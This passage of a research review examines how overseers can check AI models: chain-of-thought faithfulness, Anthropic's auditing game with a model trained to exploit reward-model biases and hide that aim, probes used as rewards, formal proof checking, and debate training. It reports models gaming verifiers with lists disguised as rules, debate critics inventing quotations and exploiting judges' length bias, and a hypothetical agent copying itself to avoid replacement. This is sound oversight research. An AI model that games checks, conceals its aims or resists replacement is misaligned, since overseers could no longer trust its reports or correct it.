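The easiest way to learn why a model gave an answer is to read the reasoning it writes first, its chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that this text often leaves out what determined the answer. In one experiment, researchers arranged the multiple-choice examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same place. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed this pattern but never mentioned it in their explanations, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% when it pointed to a wrong answer. In another experiment, researchers put an answer into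 the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

An explanation can also be valid without describing how the model reached its answer. Researchers traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's computation as it added 36 and 59, and found that it combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. A grader that checked this explanation would find no error in it.

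Barez and colleagues cite other researchers' warning that tests with planted hints can overstate the problem. They also accept that a chain of thought can be useful without describing every internal step, and recommend that developers keep using it for monitoring, but they object to treating it as sufficient. They estimate that 21.7% of a sample of 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods relied on the text as an account of the model's computation.

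*When Confidence Rises Too Early*, the study in which reward models favored justifications that a policy had built backward from a leaked answer, tests a signal that doesn't depend on how good the reasoning sounds. After each step of the reasoning, the researchers add a marker that makes the model answer immediately. They then measure how concentrated its probabilities are:

$$C = \sum_i p(i)\,\log_2 p(i)$$

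Here p(i) is the probability that the model assigns to i as the next token. C is 0, its highest value, when the model is certain of its answer. An even split between two answers gives −1, and a 99-to-1 split gives about −0.08. In honest reasoning on a hard problem, C tends to rise gradually over the steps. When the model is working backward from a leaked answer, C is often high from the start.

The researchers compared the confidence signal with GPT-4o, which read the reasoning and looked for signs of a shortcut. They scored both by F1, a measure that reaches 1 only if a detector catches every shortcut and raises no false alarms. For a small Qwen model that had learned to use hidden hints, the confidence signal scored 0.90 on mathematics and 0.75 on code, against 0.62 and 0.38 for GPT-4o. When the hint was an open statement that a professor favored a certain answer, both scored about 0.63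 on code.

The researchers then gave this information to two leading reward models. Without it, the share of accepted mathematics answers that were honestly reasoned was 9.4 percentage points lower than the share that were correct. Adding a warning sentence to each flagged answer narrowed the gap without lowering accuracy. A plain warning worked better than one that gave a numerical probability, perhaps because the reward models respond to the general sense of a text and make little use of numbers. The reward models were reacting to a label from another tool and had not become better at following the reasoning themselves.

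A model that knows the answer to an easy question will also be confident from the start, so the signal could flag an honest model. The mathematics experiments used only challenging questions, so they don't show how often this would happen on easy ones.

### Telling identical classifiers apart

A simpler problem shows what internal evidence could add. Suppose two classifiers give the same output on every input that people can label, but one uses the intended rule and the other uses a shortcut, so they will disagree on other inputs. The overseer has to identify the one that uses the intended rule without labeled examples on which they differ. Their outputs can't reveal which one it is, so the overseer must look at how each classifier reaches them.

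In 2024, researchers solved a small case of this problem. They trained the last layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to sort biographies by profession, using data in which profession and gender always went together. The classifier mostly learned to use gender as a shortcut. On balanced data, its output matched the person's gender 87% of the time and their profession only 62% of the time.

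To find this out without the balanced data, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's internal activations into many separate features, each of which ideally responds to one concept. The researchers identified the 67 features that most influenced the classifier's outputs and read the text that activated them. Fifty-five related to gender. Switching those off raised accuracy on profession to 89%, and retraining the last layer with them off raised it to 93%, the same as a classifier trained directly on balanced data.

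The method worked because a person can tell a feature for gender from a feature for profession. The diamond problem is harder because the overseer would have to distinguish a feature for "true" from one for "true according to experts." Researchers usually identify a feature by the text that activates it, and these two would respond to the same text wherever experts are right. Studying how a feature connects to others might solve this. For instance, if a classifier that should report the truth used a feature for how clever the questioner is, an overseer would have reason to be suspicious.

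Many studies use probes, which are small classifiers trained to read some property from a model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a complex probe may compute the property itself from incidental signals, so its success would show only that the information was recoverable. It recommends using simple probes and comparing them with probes trained on random representations. Probes can also fail on cases unlike those they were trained on. One built to detect deliberate deception failed on answers that had become misleading through ordinary training.

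### An audit of a model with a hidden aim

The best-known trial of these methods on a large model is the auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic. They first trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is out of place. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases.

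Afterward, the model also exploited the other five biases far more often, although training had never rewarded this. It even exploited new biases described in a news article in its prompt. This suggests that it had become reward-seeking, choosing its behavior by what it believed the grader rewarded. Marks and colleagues also trained it to conceal this.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. To succeed, a team had to trace the model's odd behavior to its beliefs about reward models and list more than 90% of the biases. Three teams received the model's weights and a large sample of its training data, in which about one document in 10,000 concerned the biases.

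| Team | Access | Route to the answer | Hours elapsed | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | An internal feature that responded to reward-model biases | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Prompts that made the model reveal secrets, then internal features | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Prompts that made the model reveal secrets, then a keyword search of the data | 6 | 10 |
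| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Did not find it | More than 14 | More than 70 |

The game supports the claim that overseers should know how a model was made more strongly than the claim that they should look inside it. The fastest team did use a sparse autoencoder, and Team 4, which was limited to conversation, failed. But Team 3 never used the weights. It started the model's reply with words such as "I should remember not to mention," let the model continue, and collected hints about reward models. Its advantage over Team 4 was the training data.

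A later check weakened Team 1's result too. That team's researcher had given the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviors and looked at which features became active. Marks and colleagues found that an ordinary search of the training data for text with a similar meaning, which didn't use the audited model, returned one of the invented documents in 20th place.

Sparse autoencoders sometimes succeeded where the search failed. For a conversation in which the model put chocolate in a recipe, the search usually found nothing useful, but the feature for reward-model biases was active. Marks and colleagues conclude that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, can in principle help with audits, but that more blinded trials are needed to establish whether it does in practice. Only four teams took part, and they differed in size and background. The invented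 documents also stated the model's secret outright, which may have made the game too easy for anyone with the data.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the experiment with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and trained the model harder to keep its secret. Attempts to make it confess almost always failed, including two methods that had worked on the original experiment's model. One sparse autoencoder feature still became active when the model exploited a bias, whether it was recommending a film or adding needless decimal places. The autoencoder came from the unmodified Llama model, so its training had not involved the invented documents. But the feature also responded to chemistry terms and other technical text. Sheshadri and colleagues ran no auditing game, and don't know whether investigators would have recognized what the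 feature meant.

### Rewards from inside the model

If a model's internals contain information about whether its statements are true, developers could use that information as a reward. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire did this in *Features as Rewards* to reduce false factual claims by Google's Gemma 3 12B. Another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, searched the web to label claims as supported or false, and the researchers trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict these labels. When a probe flagged a claim, the model being trained could maintain, retract or correct it. Other probes scored its retractions and corrections, and those scores supplied the reward.

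The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of that reduction, 10 points came from the policy making fewer false claims in its ordinary writing, 13 from successful retractions and corrections, and 35 from inserting those into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more careful. The probes cost about $3,800 to run for the first 300 training steps, while Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini would have cost about $344,000. The probes were also almost 15 percentage points better than Gemma's own written ratings at choosing the best of 256 corrections, which shows that the model's activations contained information about quality that its stated judgments did not.

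Many safety researchers distrust this kind of training because a policy might learn to fool the probe, which would then be useless to overseers. Prasad and colleagues reduced the risk by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the policy's text. The policy therefore couldn't earn reward by changing its own activations, but it could still have learned to write text that fooled the probes.

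Prasad and colleagues found little sign that the policy had learned to fool the probes. After training, the probes selected corrections about equally well from the policy's own activations and from the frozen copy's. The policy also made as many factual claims as before, about 63 per answer, so it hadn't improved by saying less. But training lasted only 360 steps, the comparison of activations covered a single run, and Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final evaluation. The researchers say that further optimization might well make fooling the probe the easier option.

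Even when training against a probe makes it inaccurate, the model may still contain the information the probe used. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) reports that new probes, trained after the model had been optimized against the old ones, often detected toxic text about as accurately as before. This is encouraging for developers who can keep labeling new examples, but less so where people can't tell which examples are bad.

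Internal features can also correct an existing reward. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use them to find concepts that separate preferred answers from rejected ones, so that a developer can decide which of these a model should learn. In training with a penalty for drift, the ideal policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor that depends on its reward r:

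$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here π₀ is the starting model, y is an answer to the prompt x, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, an unwanted concept that adds 0.7 to the reward roughly doubles the relative probability of answers that express it. Subtracting a score for the concept, read from the model's internals, from the reward cancels this effect.

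To test the idea, Bhalla and colleagues rewrote or replaced the training answers for 5% of the prompts to teach a Llama model traits such as overconfidence and formality. Correcting the reward substantially reduced the traits. But the researchers knew what to look for because they had planted the traits themselves. The correction also has the same form as the length penalty that made a small Llama model more confident and less accurate, so a developer would have to check that removing one concept hadn't strengthened another.

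The dispute over such methods is partly about what would be left to check the model with. A commenter on the February 2026 post *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that interpretability should be kept out of training so that it can serve as a test of alignment. The post takes no position on whether developers should train their largest models this way, but holds that not finding out would be a mistake. In July, *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* proposed a middle course in which developers may train on some internal signals if they keep other reliable checks out of training. This works only if the checks are independent enough that training on one leaves the others reliable.

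### Whether anyone can show that they understand

A test of understanding is still a test on some set of cases. Causal scrubbing measures whether an explanation holds on average over the inputs a researcher chooses. An explanation could do well on that measure and still miss a rare input on which the model does something dangerous. Critics find the same failing in behavioral tests. Supporters of the 2023 argument acknowledge this and want standards based on the worst case. Testing on the whole training distribution would help, but dangerous situations may lie outside it.

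The experiment with biographies gives a partial answer. Even if the researchers had examined only biographies in which gender and profession went together, they could have discovered that the classifier would fail on the others. Knowing the mechanism let them predict behavior beyond the cases they had inspected. Nobody has done the same for a large model's aims, where the relevant features are much harder to name.

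Internal evidence might also fail to persuade anyone. A company with a valuable product could easily dismiss a feature that activates on both exploited biases and chemistry terms, and few outsiders could judge the dispute. Supporters reply that the public already expects the makers of powerful technology to understand it. Internal evidence can also lead to evidence that outsiders can judge. In the auditing game, Team 1 used a feature to find documents that anyone could read, and those documents provided the convincing evidence.

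The most practical objection is that the tools are not ready. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (March 2026), Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young wrote that "practically all useful assessments are behavioral," because researchers can't yet judge a model's safety rigorously from its internals. The later results on confidence signals and reward correction don't overturn this, because they come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and in nearly every case the researchers had created the fault they then detected.

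Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also criticize common behavioral tests, many of which describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. They doubt that the model's answer predicts how it would act as an agent. A model might say it would never copy itself to avoid replacement, but an agent at work would have to infer from scattered emails and chat messages that it was going to be replaced, and it would have the tools to act. They propose testing agents in realistic conditions, which would improve the behavioral evidence but would still depend on the agent not recognizing the test.

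## The view that the checking procedure matters more than the judge's understanding

Tools for reading a model's aims are not ready, and a capable agent may recognize a behavioral test. Some researchers would therefore focus on the procedure an overseer follows. In their view, a weak judge can be reliable if the procedure gives it a question it can answer. For example, a programmer who couldn't write an operating system can still confirm that a particular input crashes one. If another model has a strong incentive to find that input, the programmer may not need to understand the rest of the code.

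### Why checking can be easier than producing

This hope rests on the principle that evaluating work is easier than producing it, which Leike (2023) defended in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to other researchers. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and most people can choose a smartphone but not build one. Computer scientists believe something similar holds for many mathematical problems, where a computer can check a proposed solution quickly but may take far too long to find one.

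Leike's main example is a language model that writes a whole code base. People are bad at finding bugs, which is why so much software contains them. But if a second model identifies the faulty line and an input that triggers the fault, a person can check the claim by running the program on that input.

Having a second model search for bugs helps more with confirming bugs than with ruling them out. A person can verify a bug that the model reports, but the absence of a report doesn't show that the code is sound. However good the judge is, the procedure is limited by how reliably the model finds bugs. If a program has 20 serious bugs and the model finds each one with 90% probability, independently of the others, it will find all 20 only about 12% of the time.

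Leike also gave exceptions, mostly from cryptography. Encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a scribble is yours. A listener replied that digital signatures work the other way, because only the holder of a secret key can produce one but anyone can verify it. Digital signatures are designed to be easy to verify, which suggests that an overseer can sometimes make work easier to check by requiring it in a particular form.

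Leike proposed a randomized trial to measure whether an aid to evaluation works. Researchers plant a subtle flaw in a real answer, show each evaluator either the original or the flawed version, and give some evaluators the aid. If the aid works, those evaluators should find the flaw more often. Leike and colleagues had already tried something similar with summaries, and people who read critiques written by a language model found more flaws. The listeners raised the concern that an edit may leave traces, and an assistant could learn to detect the editing instead of the error. This problem also affects graders. Leike agreed that removing such traces could be difficult.

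Leike hoped to extend the principle in stages. Developers would train an assistant on tasks that people can evaluate alone, use it to help people evaluate harder tasks, and then train a better assistant on those. It is hard to tell which tasks people can still evaluate with the help they have. A model might be better than its overseers at identifying these tasks, and might act without constraint on the rest.

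### A checker that understands nothing

A proof checker, such as the program Lean, is the clearest example of a weak judge that works. Every step in a formal proof must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and the checker confirms the steps one at a time. It does not need to understand what the theorem means or why it matters. It rejects the proof if any step is invalid, and confident wording does not change the result. On the narrow question of whether a proof establishes a given statement, the checker passes both halves of the test for an understanding grader.

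Automated checking allows people to rely on proofs that nobody could read. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Someone reading one line a second without a break would need almost six years to finish. Because a program checks every line, it doesn't matter that an AI model wrote the proofs.

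But a person still has to understand what the proofs establish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) says they concern particular points where fuzz tests enter the libraries. A fuzz test feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. The proofs show that for every input under 64 megabytes, the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. No number of fuzz tests could establish that. But a library could satisfy this property and still return wrong answers. The guarantee also applies to a model of the processor and operating system, which could differ from the real ones.

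For one verification project, the Ethereum Foundation lists what a reader must still trust after the checker accepts a proof. The list includes the official description of the processor, the tools that translate code into the checker's language, and the theorem statements, with any assumptions behind them.

Some statements are much harder to check than others. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a proof of 13 million lines, but the theorem fits in one sentence: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians have agreed for centuries on what that means. A large program has no such agreed statement of what it should do, so somebody has to write one. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification and assumptions.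 They were responding to an Anthropic engineer who had used Claude to formalize some code and produced 16 sets of fixes. They accept that the bugs were real, but say such a run doesn't yet show that the code is correct.

### A sound check of the wrong property

A specification can be wrong without producing an error message. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) examines programs that language models write in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny program can include guarantees about its result, which the verifier checks. If the program includes none, the verifier may accept it anyway. The paper proposes an automatic filter that requires at least one guarantee to refer to a definition in a separate specification, but acknowledges that the filter would still admit a definition that is true of everything. For example, if "sorted" is defined so that every list counts as sorted,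 a program that leaves a list unchanged can be proved to sort it.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* that models exploit a gap of this sort. They gave language models descriptions of trains and their cars, with each train labeled eastbound or westbound, and asked for a rule that explained the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car." The usual check runs the rule on the same trains to see whether it gives the right labels. But a list stating that train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound, and so on also passes this check, even though it contains no rule.

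To catch this, Helff and colleagues ran each answer again after renaming every train and car but not changing their colors or other properties. A real rule works just as well under the new names, while a list of specific trains fails because it uses names that no longer appear.

They tested models on 1,000 tasks in four groups of increasing difficulty. The table shows results for the hardest 250. The middle column includes every answer that passed the usual check, whether or not it also passed the other one.

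| Model | Accepted by the usual check | Still accepted after renaming |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 68% | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 30% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 77% | 3% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2% | 2% |

The smallest GPT-5 model did best on the hardest tasks by the usual check, though it found a real rule in only 3% of them. Some answers named the eastbound trains one by one. But in at least one case, GPT-5 wrote the list in the form of a rule, saying that a train is eastbound if it has this car, or that car, and so on through the named cars. A person skimming the answer might have taken it for a real rule.

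Helff and colleagues attribute the lists to reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, because no model without that training produced any. This comparison is fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how it trained its models, and two of the three Olmo models in the study produced no lists despite having such training. Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, one rewarded by the usual check and the other by the renaming check. With the usual check, the reward and the score after renaming rose together for about 250 steps and then diverged. By step 500, the gap was about 3.5 points on a scale of 10. With the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero.

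The repair supports the procedural view, because the improved checker understands trains no better than the old one. But a person had to notice the difference between a list and a rule, and think of a test that separates the two.

### Debate

Most of what people ask of AI models has no formal statement to check. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate for such cases. Developers would train models to argue against each other and reward whichever one convinced a judge. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than a true one against a capable opponent looking for the mistake.

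A long calculation shows how this could work in principle. Suppose two debaters get different results from a calculation with a million steps, too many for the judge to repeat. The judge can ask both for their value at the halfway point. If the values match, the dispute is about the second half; if not, it is about the first. Each question halves the disputed stretch. After 20 questions, the debaters disagree about a single step, which the judge can check, so a debater who has been honest throughout wins.

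Ordinary arguments rarely divide so neatly. Computer scientists have proved that a weak verifier can confirm claims far beyond its own abilities by questioning a powerful but untrusted prover. But in the discussion after Leike's talk, a participant pointed out that the proof depends on turning the claim into algebra. The participant had looked for a comparable method for everyday reasoning and had not found one.

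*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) recounts the mixed results of early debate experiments. In 2022, short debates between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy on a reading test. Later work with language models found benefits when the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see, but the benefits were less consistent when the debaters and the judge had the same information.

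The judge's own ability also matters. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and gets no reply. Debate did better only when the weak judge's ability was above a certain level. According to Kenton and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), by the same researchers, found that the critic must also be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

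### Training with a critic

Those experiments mostly tested models that had not learned to debate. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model through debate and measured how accurate the judge remained. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. The problems resembled those in the AIME mathematics competition, and the judge could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so a weaker model was then supervising a stronger one.

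The same policy acted as the generator, which wrote a solution, and as the critic, which read the solution and wrote a short critique. The judge saw the problem, the solution and the critique, but not the policy's private reasoning, and decided eight times per solution whether the final answer was correct. If six of the eight decisions accepted the answer, the generator received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic therefore gained whenever the judge rejected an answer, even a correct one.

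Kenton and colleagues compared debate training with training the generator against the same judge without a critic, and with training it on the answer key. In the first two experiments, they used the key only to measure the results. On problems outside the training data, accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods.

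The two-point gain is small and matters less than how accuracy changed later in training. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak, but without a critic it peaked and then fell as the policy learned to get wrong answers accepted. For most real tasks, developers have no answer key, so they can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training then.

To measure the judge's reliability, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. It compares the judge's decisions with the answer key:

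$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here a and b are the numbers of correct answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and c and d are the same counts for wrong answers. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose decisions are unrelated to correctness scores about 0. A judge that accepts 540 of 600 correct answers and 40 of 400 wrong ones has an MCC of 0.79. If the policy learns to get 300 of the 400 wrong answers accepted, the MCC falls to 0.20, although the judge still gets 64% of its decisions right.

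The judge's MCC fell steadily during training without a critic but remained stable for much longer with debate. The critic learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, which persuaded the judge, and the judge continued to work through the solutions carefully. The critic also learned to raise quibbles about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. These occasionally swayed some of the judge's eight decisions but seldom most of them.

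The comparison rests on four training runs with debate, three without a critic and only one with the answer key. To keep debate stable, Kenton and colleagues also cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the generator. Slower learning alone could delay the point at which a policy exploits its judge, so the critic may not be the only reason for the stability. The researchers say they don't fully understand why debate helped.

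It is also unclear how much the critic has to learn. In preliminary tests, debate with a critic that didn't learn did no better than training without a critic. Instead of training a model, another group sampled many answers and chose the best one. They found that a critic helped but that optimizing the critic added little.

### A weaker judge and another round

If procedure can substitute for understanding, it should help a weak judge most. Kenton and colleagues tested this by switching off the judge's private reasoning and limiting its visible response to under fifty words, so the judge was unlikely to solve the problems itself. They compared training with no critic, with a critique, and with a critique followed by a rebuttal from the generator.

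The judge stayed most reliable with the rebuttal and least reliable with no critic, and the policy's accuracy followed the same order. Training against the weakened judge with a rebuttal produced almost the same accuracy as training against the normal judge with only a critique. The normal judge gained nothing from a rebuttal. The rebuttal made up for much of the weakened judge's lost ability, which is some of the best evidence for the procedural view.

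The debates were less encouraging. The critic invented quotations and falsely accused the generator of misreading the problem, and it easily swayed the weakened judge. When the generator could reply, it used bold type, capital letters and accusations. The judge paid more attention to the mathematics after the rebuttal, but neither debater had learned to argue honestly.

Kenton and colleagues also told the generator to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to a similar peak, because solving the problem was still the easier way to win. They describe this as a mild test. A model that had acquired a hidden aim in training, like the one in Anthropic's auditing game, might not lose it so easily.

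### When the critic misleads the judge

A critic that looks for errors in the solution can also look for weaknesses in the judge. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer responses until it won on almost every problem. It was exploiting the judge's bias toward length, which many reward models share. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think that without a restriction of this kind, debate training will probably teach the critic to exploit the judge. However, a critic limited to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error.

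In another 2026 experiment, researchers used a Qwen model for both sides of the debate and a smaller Llama model as the judge, with problems from a standard mathematics test. In one version, the critic spoke again after the rebuttal, and the generator could not reply. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. Sometimes it first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in its final turn. After about 50 training steps, the judge became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more correct solutions.

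The generator's accuracy still rose, probably because training compares answers to the same question. If the judge accepts 10% of correct answers and only 5% of wrong ones, correct answers still receive more reward on average. As with random rewards, a judge good enough for training may be no help in deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

The researchers blamed their debate rules, which always rewarded the critic for a rejection and gave it the last word. But Kenton and colleagues' two-turn debates had both features without the same collapse. Kenton's group points instead to the difficulty of the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, and Kenton's group thinks this led the other researchers to restrict its reasoning. The policy that Kenton's group trained still had a lot to learn. The group's word limits and stronger judge may also have helped. When the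 other researchers replaced the Llama judge with the Qwen model itself, the decline was more gradual.

A further experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests that the judge remains a bottleneck, because a critic that can identify correct solutions can't necessarily persuade a weak judge. They trained only the critic, this time with the answer key. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the right verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too resistant to changing its verdict.

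The judge also had a harder task than necessary. It had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution with a faulty step can still reach the right answer, so even after the critic exposed such a step, the judge might have to solve the problem itself. In the million-step calculation, by contrast, checking the last disputed step settles the matter. Asking whether a particular step is valid would suit a weak judge better, but training would then have to reward the generator for sound reasoning as well as for the right answer.

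### Work with no deciding step

Some work can't be judged by looking for a single failed step. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers this problem in an essay about using AI models for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. In some fields, researchers can measure progress with a single number, such as how well a model predicts text. Physicists and biologists also have to judge whether an experiment was informative and what its results mean, but further experiments and mathematics settle many of their disputes. In philosophy and long-range forecasting, people can often do little more than think and argue, with no later result to show who was right.

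Carlsmith calls this last sort of work conceptual research, and notes that people have a poor record of evaluating it. Experts still disagree about it much more than they do in the sciences. Some alignment research is conceptual, including attempts to identify how an AI system might become dangerous and to develop overall strategies for preventing it. Even deciding to trust an AI model with alignment research would require someone to combine many sorts of evidence into one judgment of risk.

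Breaking a question into parts, or hearing two sides argue it, may not help enough. Carlsmith imagines a large team of ordinary online workers assessing a new result in string theory. Even if they divided the work into small tasks and listened to AI models debate the relevant points, they would be badly placed to decide whether the research was good. Human physicists might be in the same position with string theory far beyond their own level.

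Leike was more hopeful about alignment research. He argued that if recognizing a good idea were as hard as having one, researchers could never convince each other of anything. This is a reasonable argument that people can recognize good ideas when someone explains them, but a weaker argument that they can reject bad ones, especially from a model that has learned to make its proposals look good. Leike acknowledged that a proposal might have a fundamental flaw that people would struggle to find.

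Carlsmith's answer is to begin with research that experiments can test. AI models that did this research well could test debate and similar procedures many times, and people could then use those procedures with more confidence on conceptual work. The immediate aim would be research at the level of the best human experts, which should be much easier to evaluate than research far beyond it. Where people can't judge the work itself, they would have to rely more on evidence about the model that produced it, including its internals and its behavior on tasks they can check.

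Ideas can also move from one category to another. Carlsmith lists the 2018 proposal for debate as an example of conceptual research, since nobody could properly test it at the time. Eight years later, Kenton and colleagues trained a capable model with debate in mathematics, where they could use an answer key to check whether it had worked. They think the most important open question is whether debate transfers to tasks without an answer key, because a judge may find it much harder there to tell a persuasive or flattering argument from a sound one.

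## Do reward models respond to correctness or to its usual signs?

Debate still needs a judge that can tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one, and a reward model used for training needs a similar ability. Researchers can test what a grader responds to without training a policy. They keep the grader's weights fixed, change its input and record how much its score changes. They can also train a reward model many times, leaving out different examples, to see what it learned from each one. These experiments locate a grader's mistakes, but they can't show how readily a policy would find them.

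### Grading a solution without its question

The simplest alteration is to delete the question. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested this on four reward models that score mathematical solutions. Two were Skywork process reward models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The other two were 8-billion-parameter Llama models, one a process reward model and one an outcome reward model. The problems came from five collections, ranging from school word problems to olympiad questions.

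For each problem, a language model wrote 32 solutions. Xu and colleagues scored each solution with reward models, then deleted part of the input and measured how much the score changed. They deleted the question, the first half of the solution, the second half, or everything except the final answer. With the smaller Skywork model, deleting the question generally changed the score least, and deleting all the reasoning changed it most.

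Even small changes in score can alter a ranking, so they also ran best-of-N selection. The table shows how often the chosen solution had the right final answer, averaged over four of the collections. The columns differ so much because a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the solutions for the first column and a much weaker Llama model wrote the rest.

| What the reward model read | Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | Llama outcome model, best of 8 | Llama process model, best of 8 |
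|---|---|---|---|
| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| Solution only | 66.1% | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| Question and second half of solution | 65.5% | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| Question and first half of solution | 64.6% | 32.6% | 29.7% |
| Full solution with another problem's question | 65.4% | 24.0% | 23.2% |
| No selection (a single solution) | 64.4% | 24.8% | 24.8% |

Without the question, the Skywork model kept about four fifths of its gain over a single solution, and the Llama models kept between 70% and 80% of theirs. The larger Skywork model scored 67.4% with the question and 67.2% without it. The Skywork gains are only two or three points, so chance could easily affect them. When the smaller Skywork model chose among four solutions instead of 16, it lost half of its gain without the question. The Llama results are more reliable because selection helped those models much more.

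A grader can choose well between solutions without seeing the question, because each solution contains a lot of evidence about whether it is correct. Suppose a baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 30 rolls. One solution calculates 12 × 8 = 96 and 96 − 30 = 66. Another calculates 12 × 8 = 86 and 86 − 30 = 56. The grader can reject the second solution without the question because 12 × 8 isn't 86. Solutions also tend to restate the facts they use. And since all the candidates answer the same question, the grader only has to rank them against each other.

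But a grader that doesn't see the question can't be verifying the answer. If the question said that the baker sold 30 rolls in the morning and 30 more in the afternoon, the right answer would be 36, and the first solution, with the same wording, would be wrong. The grader would have to give it the same score in both cases.

Deleting the question doesn't prove that a reward model ignores the question when it has it. The Qwen model solved about 96% of the school problems on its first attempt, so few of its solutions there can have come from misreading the question, and a grader that checked for misreadings would have found few. Deleting the question also leaves a correct solution correct, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether the reward model is sensitive to correctness.

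### When the question does change the score

Other edits by Xu and colleagues come closer to such a test. When they replaced the numbers in a question with random ones, the old solution usually no longer answered it. Replacing the numbers changed scores more than deleting or swapping the question did, especially on school problems. They reported only the size of each change, not its direction, so the figures don't show whether the scores fell.

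The selection results are clearer. With another problem's question attached, the Llama models did no better than random selection, and the larger Skywork model lost nearly all of its advantage. A wrong question did far more harm than a missing one. These reward models probably check whether the parts of the input agree, for example whether the numbers in the solution match those in the question and whether each step agrees with the one before. When the question is missing, they can still compare the steps.

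Checking for consistency is more than reacting to style, because a solution to the wrong problem can be just as fluent as a solution to the right one. But a solution can pass a consistency check and still be incorrect. In the second version of the baker's problem, a solution that subtracted 30 only once would be wrong, even though it would use numbers from the question and contain no arithmetic error.

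In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) more clearly separated the two halves of the test for understanding. They had GPT-4o edit solutions and measured how the scores from two process reward models, the larger Skywork model and one from Qwen, changed. Rewording a solution or making it wordier changed most scores by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so both models did well on the half that concerns presentation.

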